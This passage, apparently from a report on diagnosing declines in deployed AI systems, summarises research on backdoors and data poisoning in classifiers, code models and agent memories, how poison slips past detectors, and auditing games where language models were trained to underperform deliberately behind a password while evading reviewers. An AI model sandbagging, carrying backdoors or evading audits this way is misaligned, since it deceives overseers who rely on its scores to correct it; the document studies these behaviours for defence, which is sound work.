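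The date is only an estimate, and it is less accurate for gradual declines. The chart is also tuned to one size of drop. If the failure rate had risen only to 13%, the score would still fall by two points on an average day and could take many months to reach 12.

The alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas can also do this job if the company starts a new test every day, keeps them all running, and raises the alarm when any one of them fires. This weakens the guarantee. A single test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, while a series of daily tests, each with a 1% limit, guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 days. That is probably good enough for a company that can tolerate a few wasted investigations a year.

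Keeping a separate chart for each server, customer or type of request also helps a team find where performance fell. If the score climbs on one server out of twenty and stays at zero on the rest, a change in the outside world probably didn't cause the drop. But twenty charts produce roughly twenty times as many false alarms as one, so each needs a higher threshold.

### How much the mix of requests explains

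If the drop shows up everywhere, the next thing to find out is how much of it comes from a change in what users ask for. Divide the requests into groups, and let w be each group's share of requests and a its success rate. Overall accuracy is the sum of w × a over the groups. Now imagine a mixed case, with the new shares but the old success rates. Adding this imaginary accuracy and subtracting it again splits the change into two parts:

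new accuracy − old accuracy = Σ (w_new − w_old) × a_old + Σ w_new × (a_new − a_old)

The first sum is the covariate part, which is the change due to the mix of requests. The second is the change within groups. It is the concept part if the system and the marking stay the same and the groups are fine enough that the requests in each are alike, because then only a change in the right answers could have produced it.

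For the coding assistant, let group A be small bugs and group B larger features, with the same success rates as before, 95% and 70%. Group A used to make up 80% of requests, which gave the overall success rate of 90%. Suppose the product team counts the recent requests and finds that A's share has fallen to 60%. That change alone would lower the overall success rate to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70, or 85%. The company observed 80%, so the product team is right about five of the ten points, and the other five are still unexplained.

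Those five points could be noise. With 200 recent fixes, the 80% is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, and the change in mix might explain the whole drop. With 1,000 fixes, the uncertainty is about 2.5 points, and something else almost certainly contributed.

It also matters which group of tasks accounts for the five-point drop. Success might have fallen by five points in both groups, to 90% for bugs and 65% for features. Or it might have stayed at 95% for bugs and fallen to 57.5% for features. Both patterns give 80% overall. The second would fit a lowered limit on answer length, since features need longer answers.

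The split depends, though, on which change we make first. If we change the success rates before the mix in that second pattern, the fall in feature quality accounts for only 0.2 × 12.5, or 2.5 points, because features were still rare, and the change in mix accounts for the other 7.5. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes made each other worse, which added 2.5 points that belong to neither alone. Some methods use Shapley values, which average over the possible orders and here attribute 6.25 points to the mix and 3.75 to quality. That is a reasonable convention, but the company shouldn't give much weight to the exact figures.

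A bigger problem is that, for a deployed system, the second sum includes the effect of everything that the chosen groups don't capture. The right answers, the harness, the weights or the retrieval store may have changed, and any of these changes would lower success within a group. Groups can also be too coarse. If programmers now ask for larger features than before, the requests in the feature group have become harder, and the drop will show up in the second sum even though it comes from a covariate shift. And if some requests are in a programming language that nobody used last month, there is no old success rate to put into the formula. A planted page in the retrieval store would also show up in the second sum, along with the innocent causes.

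### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The calculation so far assumes that the inputs were recorded correctly, but sometimes the records are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. One week, recorded listening falls. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before and the model has wrong inputs. The recorded inputs can shift in exactly the same way in both cases.

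The service won't know for weeks who left, so it has to estimate how well the model is doing now. It could give more weight to old cases with known outcomes that resemble today's subscribers, which assumes the population changed. Or it could alter the old records to look like today's and keep the old outcomes, which assumes the record-keeping changed. Leest and colleagues tried both on a real dataset with simulated changes. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many departures the model catches with how many of its warnings are right.

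| What really changed | Assuming nothing changed | Assuming the population changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users became more common | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each of the two methods works well when its assumption is true, but when the assumption is false, it gives a worse estimate than making no correction. Neither method works when both kinds of change happen together.

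They solve this by reproducing both changes on the old data. First they use the pipeline's records, such as whether each match succeeded or how old a stored summary was, to find out what broke. They damage the old cases in the same way and at the same rate. Then they reweight those cases to resemble the current population, using only information that the fault didn't touch. Finally they run the model on the reweighted cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. To see how much a repair would help, they run the test again with one fault undone.

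They tried this with six kinds of simulated fault:

- a single missing field
- a failed match between two tables
- an out-of-date summary of user activity
- a delay in processing recent events
- a changed lookup table
- a partly completed software update

The data came from twelve benchmark datasets and three larger cases covering subscriptions, taxi-style trip times and loan defaults. In the subscription case with missing data, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone, 6.3 for the method that assumes faulty records and 13.5 for assuming no change. On the twelve benchmarks, the errors were 1.7, 2.6, 5.8 and 3.4 points, in the same order. For one measure of the loan model, however, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

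The estimates of repair value may be more useful to an investigator. In a twelve-week demonstration with five planted faults, a failed match that affected a large share of users was one of the most visible problems in week 6 but was barely worth fixing, while a faulty payment lookup did the most harm. By week 12, refreshing the out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, which occurred even without the planted faults, as the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

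Leest and colleagues ran their main tests under favourable conditions, using simple faults in tables of data and assuming that the team had already identified each fault correctly. When four faults occurred together and the team knew of only some, the estimates were less accurate but still useful. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real incident, or on anything like a coding assistant.

The distinction does carry over, because a programmer's request differs from the prompt that reaches the model after the harness has trimmed it and added documents. A company that logs both can check whether the requests changed or the harness began to treat the same requests differently. This separates a change in the world from a change in the system, but it doesn't show whether a change in the system was an accident or an attack. The method will estimate the same damage whether a failed match lost the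 listening records or an insider deleted them.

### Tests that assume an opponent

Ordinary drift detectors measure how much the data have changed, regardless of who changed them. This is a weakness in systems that keep learning from incoming data, because an attacker can feed in false examples until the system adapts to them. Korycki and Krawczyk's *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* presents a detector meant to respond to genuine drift and ignore drift caused by such poisoning.

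The detector is a small neural network that learns to compress each batch of data and reconstruct it. If the data have changed, the reconstructions get worse, so the detector tracks the trend in reconstruction error from batch to batch. It signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one. Two additions are meant to protect the detector from poisoned data. One limits how much any extreme example can influence the network's learning, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

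Korycki and Krawczyk assume an attacker who knows the data well and wants to damage the system without attracting notice. The attacker may plant individual bad examples or a cluster that looks like a new pattern. They also assume that poisoned data is usually a small part of the stream and may come in bursts, while a genuine change becomes more and more common. This is plausible for an outsider with limited access, but a patient attacker could break the assumption by slowly increasing the share of poisoned data so that it grows like a real trend.

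They compared their detector with five standard detectors on twelve data streams. In one experiment they gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples, and in another they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. Their detector came first on all twelve streams in both experiments. Under the heaviest attacks with false patterns, classifiers that relied on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing. The size of the advantage is hard to judge, because the formula for their summary score defines a loss, while the tables treat the highest score as the best.

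The attacks were also rather mild in one respect. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish noise from malice, but their first attack is noise, since it gives random wrong labels to randomly chosen examples. The false patterns came from standard data generators, and no attacker adjusted them to get past this detector. The detector also can't attribute drift to poisoning. It is meant to keep a system working through an attack, so its only outputs are "drift" and "no drift".

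Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, come closer to separating hostile changes from harmless ones, though for a different kind of attack. They look for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate alterations that make a classifier go wrong. The model itself and its training data are untouched. Their method compares a batch of incoming images with a trusted set, using the permutation test from earlier in this section but measuring something more specific than a gap in averages. One measure is how widely the images are spread out in the classifier's internal representation:

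(spread of trusted images − spread of incoming images)²

The other adds a little random noise to each image and measures how the internal representation changes. Altered images tend to be close to the border between two labels, so noise should affect them differently from normal ones.

In the main experiment, the combined test caught every batch of ten images whose pixel values had been altered by at most 4 steps on the 255-step scale, while an older test caught 29%. When the attacker knew about the test and tried to evade it, the rate fell to 82% for batches of ten but was almost 100% for batches of twenty. Mixing altered images with normal ones hid them much better. When one image in five was altered, the test caught 35% of batches of 50. When one in twenty was altered, it caught only 40% of batches of 1,000, even though the alterations were twice as large.

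A test like this detects any difference in the quantities it measures, hostile or not. To test a harmless shift, Zhou and colleagues used normal photographs from a separate collection with the same categories. At the standard 5% setting, the two measures wrongly flagged 8% and 10% of these batches, while catching every altered batch. With the thresholds raised so that only 1% of the harmless batches were flagged, the measures still caught more than 99% of the altered ones.

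This result is encouraging, but it comes from a test with only one small harmless shift. The requests a coding assistant receives can change far more than photographs differ between two similar collections. The operator also needs examples of harmless change to set the threshold, and future harmless changes may be larger. The method works only if the attacker alters each input slightly, attacks often enough to affect the batch, and leaves the trusted set alone. The operator also needs access to the classifier's internals, which a company that rents its model won't have.

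### Malware, where opponents cause part of the drift

Sabotage and ordinary drift are harder to tell apart in malware detection. A detector learns from programs that analysts have labelled harmful or harmless, and it gets worse as new programs appear. Some of that decline is innocent, since developers of ordinary software move to new libraries and new versions of the operating system. But malware writers also rewrite their programs, often to escape detection. Part of the decline is therefore deliberate, even though nobody has touched the detector, its training data or its servers.

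The drop can still be split up arithmetically. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families it knows and 45% from new ones. If new families grow from 10% to 30% of all malware, its overall detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, and the change in mix explains all ten points. In the coding company, that would be a reason to stop looking for a saboteur, but it isn't one here because opponents wrote the new families.

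The assumptions about attackers also fit malware poorly. Korycki and Krawczyk designed their detector for data in which hostile examples are a minority among honest ones, but every malicious program is the work of an opponent. Two of their own twelve streams consist of network traffic with attacks in it. They counted changes in the attackers' methods as genuine drift, and only the poison they added themselves as hostile. That was the right choice for their purpose, since a detector should learn about new attacks, but it means that drift they counted as genuine could also be the work of an opponent. The test by Zhou and colleagues is designed for small alterations, but an attacker can rewrite as much of a malicious program as he likes, so long as it still runs.

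A better question for a malware team is probably how the opponents made the detector worse. If they only wrote new malware, the remedy is to collect samples and retrain. If they slipped misleading samples into the detector's training data, retraining makes things worse. An archive of old malware can help to tell these apart. If the malware is merely new, the detector should still catch the old samples as well as before. If it starts to miss them after retraining, the retraining caused the problem, perhaps through poisoned samples, or perhaps because recent examples crowded out the old ones. The catch rate can't distinguish between these two causes, so the team has to examine the training samples and find out who submitted them.

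## Experiments with planted poison

Real poisoning cases are a poor test of a detection method, because investigators rarely know how much poison there was or what it did. Researchers therefore poison their own models, so that they know what was planted and can check whether a method finds it without flagging anything else. These experiments show that investigators can often find poison when they know somebody planted it, but the results are much less useful when investigators don't know whether there is any.

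### What poison does to average performance

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so its effect on average performance depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose a backdoor in the coding company's assistant spoils every fix whose request contains a certain phrase. If one request in a thousand contains the phrase, the pass rate falls from 90% to 89.9%, and nobody notices. The backdoor could explain the whole fall to 80% only if the phrase appeared in one request in nine. That could happen if the phrase were the name of a popular library, but an attacker who wanted the backdoor to last would probably choose something rarer.

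Poison can improve a model's measured performance, so a team that monitors only accuracy can think the model is getting better. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained a classifier to predict from text alone whether messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare cue in some of the training messages labelled "widely forwarded", then added the same cue to other messages to see whether it would fool the classifier. As the share of "widely forwarded" training messages with the cue rose from zero to 80%, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on matching validation data also rose, from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the right label easy to predict there.

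Testing on clean data doesn't solve the problem. Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a trigger phrase in the data used to adapt a small language model to the same task. The model's coverage on clean messages, meaning how often a short list of likely labels included the right one, stayed between 88% and 90% however much poison they used. But the attack's success rate rose from 39% with no poison to 99% with the trigger in a fifth of one class's examples.

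They also prove that no statistic of this kind can reveal such a backdoor. Take a sound model and a compromised one that differ in a single term:

compromised score(x) = sound score(x) + W × v(x)

Here v(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and W is a large weight. On test data without the trigger, v is always zero, so the two models give identical outputs, and their accuracy, confidence and anything else calculated from those outputs are also identical. To tell the models apart, an investigator has to examine their internals or test them on inputs that contain the trigger.

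Inspecting a model's internals can also miss poisoning. In the Telegram experiment, the words that most influenced the classifier changed as the poison increased, but the measure of that change reached only 0.18, below the limit of 0.20 that the paper uses elsewhere to withhold approval from a model. In the language model, the same kind of check on clean text showed no sign of the backdoor.

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall performance, and these attacks are much easier to notice. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) simulated one on an image classifier that keeps learning from a stream of new data. The attacker watches the model as it learns, alters the incoming images too slightly to see, and finishes with one especially damaging batch. Accuracy on a standard collection of small photographs fell from 86.3% to 75.7%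 before the final batch and to 50.4% after it.

A general drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. It fits broad poisoning better, but only if the drop follows a round of training. The attacker in Zhu and colleagues' simulation also needed to track the model's state during training, which few outsiders could do.

### From one bad answer back to the training data

Because averages hide backdoors, tracing methods usually start from a single bad answer. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed an early method of this kind for neural networks. Imagine a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the sign has a yellow sticker on it. The investigator has a photograph that caused the mistake, the model and all of its training data. No single training image is to blame, since a backdoor usually takes many examples to plant,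 and there are far too many possible groups of images to test each one. The method instead removes groups that turn out to be innocent:

1. For each training image, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model had to forget that image. Images that taught the model similar things give similar results.
2. Use these results to sort the images into two clusters.
3. Make the model forget one cluster. This takes a little extra training, which pushes the model to give every label equal probability on those images while it keeps its answers on all the others.
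4. Show the altered model the stop sign again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
5. Split the remaining images into two new clusters and repeat until no more innocent clusters turn up. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

The fourth step compares the model's loss on the wrong label before and after forgetting, where loss is −ln p and p is the probability the model assigns to that label. In one simple backdoor experiment, the loss averaged 0.09 at the start, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. After the model forgot an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98%, because poison now made up a larger share of what the model had learned. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, or 0.1%. This gap is so large that the method rarely misclassifies a cluster.

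Shan and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged examples that were poison, and recall, the share of the poison that the method flagged. The table shows results from five of their nine experiments, each averaged over 1,000 traced errors.

| How the attacker planted the poison | Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger and false labels | 50,000 small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% |
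| Visible trigger and false labels | 1.28 million photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Real glasses as the trigger, false labels | Photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Invisible changes, correct labels | 50,000 small photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Altered features in malware data, correct labels | 600,000 programs | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The fourth of the nine rows has the lowest precision and recall. That type of poison lies close to normal images, so the method needed about eleven rounds of clustering on average, compared with about three for the simple backdoor in the first row.

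These results are excellent, but a method with 99% precision can still flag many clean examples. In the second row, a tenth of the 1.28 million images were poison. The method would flag about 128,000 images, including more than 1,000 clean ones. If those clean images came from many suppliers and the poison came from one, that supplier would still stand out. But a handful of flagged images isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

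Trying to hide the poison from the method weakened the attack, just as better concealment limited the damage from Stuxnet. When Shan and colleagues made the poison in a face-recognition experiment look more like normal data, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the method's precision fell only to 95.9%.

Poison is easier to find when the search starts from a known bad answer. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) examined methods that search a training set for poison without a known bad answer. Across 56 combinations of attack and training method, most of these methods varied widely in performance depending on the type of attack and the amount of poison. All the existing methods missed an attack that faintly alters a few images and keeps their labels correct.

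Their own method does better but needs a small set of examples the investigator knows are clean. It trains a model to have low loss on the clean set and, at the same time, high loss on the whole training set. The two objectives roughly cancel for normal training examples, which resemble the clean set. Nothing offsets the second objective for the poison, so it ends up with a high loss.

### Tracing backdoored code

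Shan and colleagues worked with classifiers, but the coding company's assistant writes programs. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present CodeTracer, a tracing method for models that write code. They argue that clustering works poorly on code because attackers write poisoned examples to look like ordinary programs. Some other tracing methods need records of how each example changed the weights (gradients), which providers of large models don't usually keep.

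CodeTracer works from the text of the code instead. First, a language model describes what is unsafe about the bad completion and ignores details such as variable names. Next, a search model compares the unsafe code with every function in the training files:

score of a file = highest similarity between the unsafe code and any one function in the file

Taking the highest score keeps a short malicious passage from being missed in a long, otherwise harmless file. Finally, a language model checks each of the highest-scoring files for the same unsafe logic.

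Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on ten attacks and three kinds of security flaw, and report high accuracy with few false identifications. The task is hard because very little of the data is poisoned. Most attacks used 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files. A tool that flagged one clean file in a thousand would wrongly flag 80 files, four times the number of poisoned examples.

CodeTracer also shows less about cause than the older method. Shan and colleagues make the model forget a group of examples and check whether the error persists. CodeTracer never removes anything, so it can show only that a training file resembles the bad completion. Public code contains many accidental security mistakes, and a careless programmer's function could match as well as a planted one. If the coding company's provider found twenty matching files, it would still need to find out who wrote them.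 Retraining a copy of the model without those files would also help, by showing whether the unsafe completions stop.

### Poisoned documents and memories

Documents that a model retrieves as it answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) are easier to test than training data, because an investigator can delete one and repeat the request without retraining the model. Even so, some tracing tools, such as RAGForensics, mainly judge the content of the retrieved documents, which works badly when a planted document looks legitimate.

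Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system of three AI agents that share a memory and write business reports together, then planted one document among 90 ordinary ones. The reports began to include customer or patient identifiers that data-protection rules prohibit. The researchers collected 64 such failures, all caused by planted documents, and applied three standard methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure from its logs.

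| Method | Cause given for the 64 failures |
|---|---|
| Examine the whole log at once | Memory in 32, the model in 32 |
| Narrow down the log by binary search | The model in all 64 |
| Go through the log step by step | Ambiguous in all 64 |

They call this kind of error the Misattribution Gap. A company that believes the second result will retrain its model and leave the planted document in place. The failures will then return, and the company may retrain again.

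The score of 64 out of 64 doesn't show whether any of the methods can tell a bad memory from a bad model, because every failure had the same true cause. A method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%. Ahad and colleagues also compare the result with 53.5% accuracy on ordinary failures, but that figure comes from a benchmark with a different task. There, the methods had to identify which agent went wrong and when, rather than choose between a model and its memory.

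The paper also offers a theorem about why the confusion arises. According to the theorem, any sequence of logs from an agent with a planted document in its memory could also have come from an agent with a clean memory and a faulty model. The proof replaces the planted document with harmless text that the system retrieves just as often, and trains the model to produce the prohibited output at the same rate as before. The paper concludes that no audit of the model alone can tell a poisoned memory from a faulty model, whether the audit uses test prompts, studies the model's internals or retrains it.

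The proof doesn't support quite so broad a conclusion. The logs include the text the agents retrieved, which differs between the two cases. Ahad and colleagues treat the difference as invisible because the planted document looks legitimate, but a person who knew the company's real rules might spot it. The agents' written reasoning can also help. With 59 of 65 planted documents, the main model they tested explicitly cited the document as its authority for including the identifier.

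Running the model with an empty memory should also separate the two cases. A model trained to misbehave will still do so, while a sound one should stop. The theorem is best understood as a limit on investigators who study only the logs or never test the model apart from its memory.

Ahad and colleagues' remedy is also an experiment. They run the system three times to confirm that the failure recurs, then remove the most frequently retrieved document and run it three more times. If the failure disappears in most of those runs, that document is the cause. Otherwise they put it back and try the next. With 91 documents, the search could take 276 runs (3 + 3 × 91), but starting with the most retrieved ones usually shortens it, because a document has to be retrieved to do harm. DriftGuard uses the same logic on an agent's notes.

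The failure recurred reliably in 24 of 25 scenarios with a planted document. The removal test identified the right document in 21 of those 24 (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. RAGForensics identified none of the planted documents. In the three scenarios the removal test missed, one model kept including patient identifiers even without the planted document, apparently because the stored reports were full of clinical vocabulary.

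The method is promising, but the claim that it raises no false alarms is weakly supported. Those results come from the sixth run of the experiment. Ahad and colleagues adjusted the procedure between runs and replaced one troublesome document before the last run. Two of the earlier runs had one false alarm each. Fourteen scenarios is also a small sample, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 19% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

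Because this test changes one thing at a time, it can miss two planted pages that each cause the failure on their own, and testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. It also can't tell a planted page from an out-of-date manual. That is mostly an advantage for a company whose product is failing, because the company can take down the bad page first and find out later who wrote it.

### When nobody planted anything

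Most of these tools assume that poisoning has occurred. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bad completions can have other causes, such as unbalanced training data, but study only those caused by backdoors. They also assume that users report bad completions honestly. The coding company can't make either assumption, because its four teams are still arguing about whether there was any poison.

In the earlier worked example, poisoning had a prior probability of 3%. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a tracing tool flags something in 90% of real poisoning cases. If it also flags something in 30% of ordinary failures, a positive result raises the probability of poisoning to only about 8%. If it flags something in only 0.1% of ordinary failures, the probability rises to about 97%. A tool's false-positive rate on ordinary failures therefore matters more here than its ability to find all the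 poison.

Shan and colleagues did check this. They reasoned that an ordinary mistake depends on much of what the model has learned, so making the model forget either of the first two clusters should disturb the mistake. But a backdoor should survive the loss of innocent data. If neither cluster looks innocent in the first round, their method stops and reports that the error did not come from poison.

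In tests on 500 ordinary mistakes and 2,000 errors caused by inputs that somebody had altered after training, the method never wrongly identified poison as the cause. If those errors are typical, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.12%, which would make a positive result strong evidence of poisoning.

However, the errors all came from image and malware classifiers with sound training data. A batch of images that a contractor had mislabelled by mistake would probably cluster much as poison does, and the method would presumably flag it. Shan and colleagues also warn of false flags, in which an attacker designs a failure so that the method points to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person check the result before anyone acts on it.

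### Poison and unusual data

New data can be unusual without being poisonous. When the coding company wins customers in a new industry, their requests may look strange to a model that has never met them. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate poison from such natural outliers by comparing the current model with an earlier version of itself:

discrepancy of x = D(earlier model's output for x, current model's output for x)

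D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs match and grows as they differ. In the experiments, the attacker tailors each poisoned image to the current model, so an older version should respond to it differently, and the discrepancy should be larger than for a clean image.

The idea worked unevenly. With one type of network, a version from 28 training rounds earlier gave an average discrepancy of 0.73 for clean images and 4.02 for poisoned ones. With another, the poisoned images scored lower than the clean ones at five of the six shorter intervals tested, and clearly higher only from 28 rounds onwards. An investigator who chose the wrong interval for that network would have suspected the clean images. Zhu and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the right interval.

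The natural outliers were photographs of house numbers, shown to a model trained on a different set of categories. The discrepancy changed more with the interval for poison than for house numbers. But this is an easy comparison, since a person could pick out the house numbers at a glance. Requests from a new industry would differ from the old ones much more subtly.

The method also relies on the attacker tailoring poison to the model's current state. Somebody who publishes bad tutorials and waits for a provider to collect them can't do that, so the discrepancy might be no larger than for any other new page. An attacker who can tailor the poison may try to keep the discrepancy small, but this weakens the attack. With the tightest limit on the discrepancy that Zhu and colleagues tested, the final batch lowered accuracy by about 5 points instead of 30.

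### Ordinary failures as a test

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, tested tools for tracing poisoning on failures that involved no attack. The tools had to identify, from the logs of teams of AI agents that had failed at their tasks, the agent whose mistake caused the failure. RAGForensics and a similar tool, RAGOrigin, were right less than 34% of the time. AgentLocate, which the researchers designed for this task, was right 69% of the time. They explain the gap by saying that attacks tend to leave detectable traces, while ordinary failures build up from small missteps and poor coordination.

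That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair because the poisoning tools look for bad documents, and here they had to name an agent. Three of the four other methods designed for ordinary failures scored only 31% to 33% with the same underlying model, so the task is hard. The experiment shows that a poisoning tool can't serve as a general diagnostic. It doesn't measure how often such a tool would flag a clean document as poisoned, which is what the coding company's security team would most need to know.

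Xia and colleagues also found that when the methods blamed the wrong agent, it was often one that checks work or looks things up late in the process, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. The coding company could make the same error by blaming the harness for fixes that were already broken when they left the model.

Even the better scores may be inflated. Many benchmarks for these methods contain failures that researchers planted, and planting can leave marks unrelated to the mistake itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined three such benchmarks and found that simple tricks matched or beat GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, on all of them. In one set of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in all but one case. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time,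 compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

Models trained on those logs learned the trick and scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. GPT-4.1 and another general-purpose model that had not been trained on the logs lost at most 9 points.

Another benchmark mixes 108 planted failures with 55 natural ones, which allows a direct comparison. The word-based classifier in the table uses only the words of one turn at a time, so it can't check a claim against what happened earlier.

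| Failures | Word-based classifier correct | GPT-4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The simple classifier does better on planted failures and GPT-4.1 does better on natural ones, so the two methods tie overall only because of the benchmark's mix. Planting may not fully explain this difference, since every coding failure in the benchmark was planted and most failures of other AI agents were natural. Among the agent failures alone, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from about 46 points to 12.5, and with only 68 cases even that could be chance.

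Xu and Gao therefore ran a further test on 468 agent failures, comparing a classifier that used a turn's words with one that used only features such as the turn's length and position. The words raised accuracy from 45% to 64% on planted errors but didn't help with natural ones, where the classifier without them did slightly better. Planted poison could be recognizable in a similar way. If so, a tracing method that finds 97% of it in an experiment might find less of a real attacker's poison.

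## Experiments with planted underperformance

The coding company's safety team suspects that the assistant is holding back, but a low score doesn't establish this. The model may lack the ability, it may be withholding it, or its instructions may fail to bring it out. To find out whether investigators can tell these apart, researchers plant underperformance by training or instructing a model to do worse than it can, then test detection methods on it. A model with a fault built in for this purpose is called a model organism.

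Nearly all of this work concerns evaluations, especially tests of dangerous abilities before release. A model has a reason to score low on those tests, since its developer may retrain or withhold it if it scores high. *Propensities Please* (2026), which designs tests for models that fake good behaviour, points out that sandbagging poses a particular difficulty because it is a shortfall from the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

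A company whose product has declined can compare its current scores with months of earlier ones. If the weights haven't changed, the model can still fix the kinds of bugs it used to fix. This mostly rules out inability as the cause of failures on old kinds of request, but not on new ones. It doesn't show whether the model is holding back or its harness now garbles the prompt. The motive is also less clear than in an evaluation, because an ordinary request to fix a bug gives the model no reason to fail.

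### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models underperformed and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had made them. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, code completion, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe, and hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

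The red team password-locked two of the models, training them to do worse unless the prompt contained a certain password. Researchers can use the password to prove that the ability is still there, and the rules required a locked model to score at least ten points higher with it on at least one task. Without its password, the model called Cedar imitated a much smaller model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the right answer, with it. The small model answered 6, so Cedar's mistake looked like an ordinary one for a weak model. Another model, Oak, held back only on the hacking exercises.

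The other three were sound, but the red team had made them look suspicious. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was underperforming, first without permission to train the models and then with it.

| Model | What the red team had done | Underperforming? | Confidence, phase one | Confidence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a smaller model on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
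| Oak | Trained it to do so only on hacking exercises, and to overuse double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Trained it to switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model in five correctly after the first phase, which took up to 160 person-hours, and two in five after a further 80. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right, and calling all five sound would have got three. After the first phase the team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. (The percentages are probably a little exaggerated, because the rules demanded at least 90% confidence in each underperforming model for a win.)

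Prior suspicion caused some of the mistakes. Yew was a padded copy of the model the blue team used as its trusted reference. The team expected something stronger, so it found ordinary weaknesses suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as possibly deliberate, partly because it was so close to 50%. The coding company's safety team could easily make the same mistake with its own logs, because it already has a theory about the assistant.

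The researchers assessed ten methods in all, some of them only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | What the investigator does | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Looks for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on sound models |
| Prompting | Tries many instructions and looks for gains | Some sound models gained more than Cedar |
| User personas | Has the model write the prompts it expects, in case they give something away | The underperforming models gave away no more than the others |
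| Deception probes | Looks for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity | Right about Cedar, no use on Oak, false alarms elsewhere |
| Sandbagging probes | Does the same, using examples of underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Weight noise | Adds random noise to the weights and looks for gains | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders | Breaks internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
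| Training on the same task | Trains on one correct demonstration | Restored the hidden ability every time, but some sound models improved too |
| Training on another task | Trains on one task and tests on the rest | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Trains the model to stop refusing requests | No gains |

Deception probes were probably the best method in the first phase. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. They gave Cedar high scores across many tasks, and higher scores when it was holding back than when it had the password. But double negatives also set the probes off, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to overrule its reading of the transcripts.

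The blue team did much better in an earlier practice game. The red team's models were simpler, one of them made obviously intentional errors, and the sound models had no strange habits. The blue team caught one of the two underperforming models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no sound model. Reading transcripts may well catch clumsy underperformance, but it failed when the red team had worked to make the underperformance look natural.

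Asking a model whether it is holding back doesn't help much either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models, including some from the game, eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3, from which the red team had built Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three. A smaller Llama model falsely confessed on six, and three other ordinary models made no false confessions. Because the rate varies between models, an investigator would need to know how often the model in question falsely confesses before relying on its answers.

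### Recovering hidden ability by training

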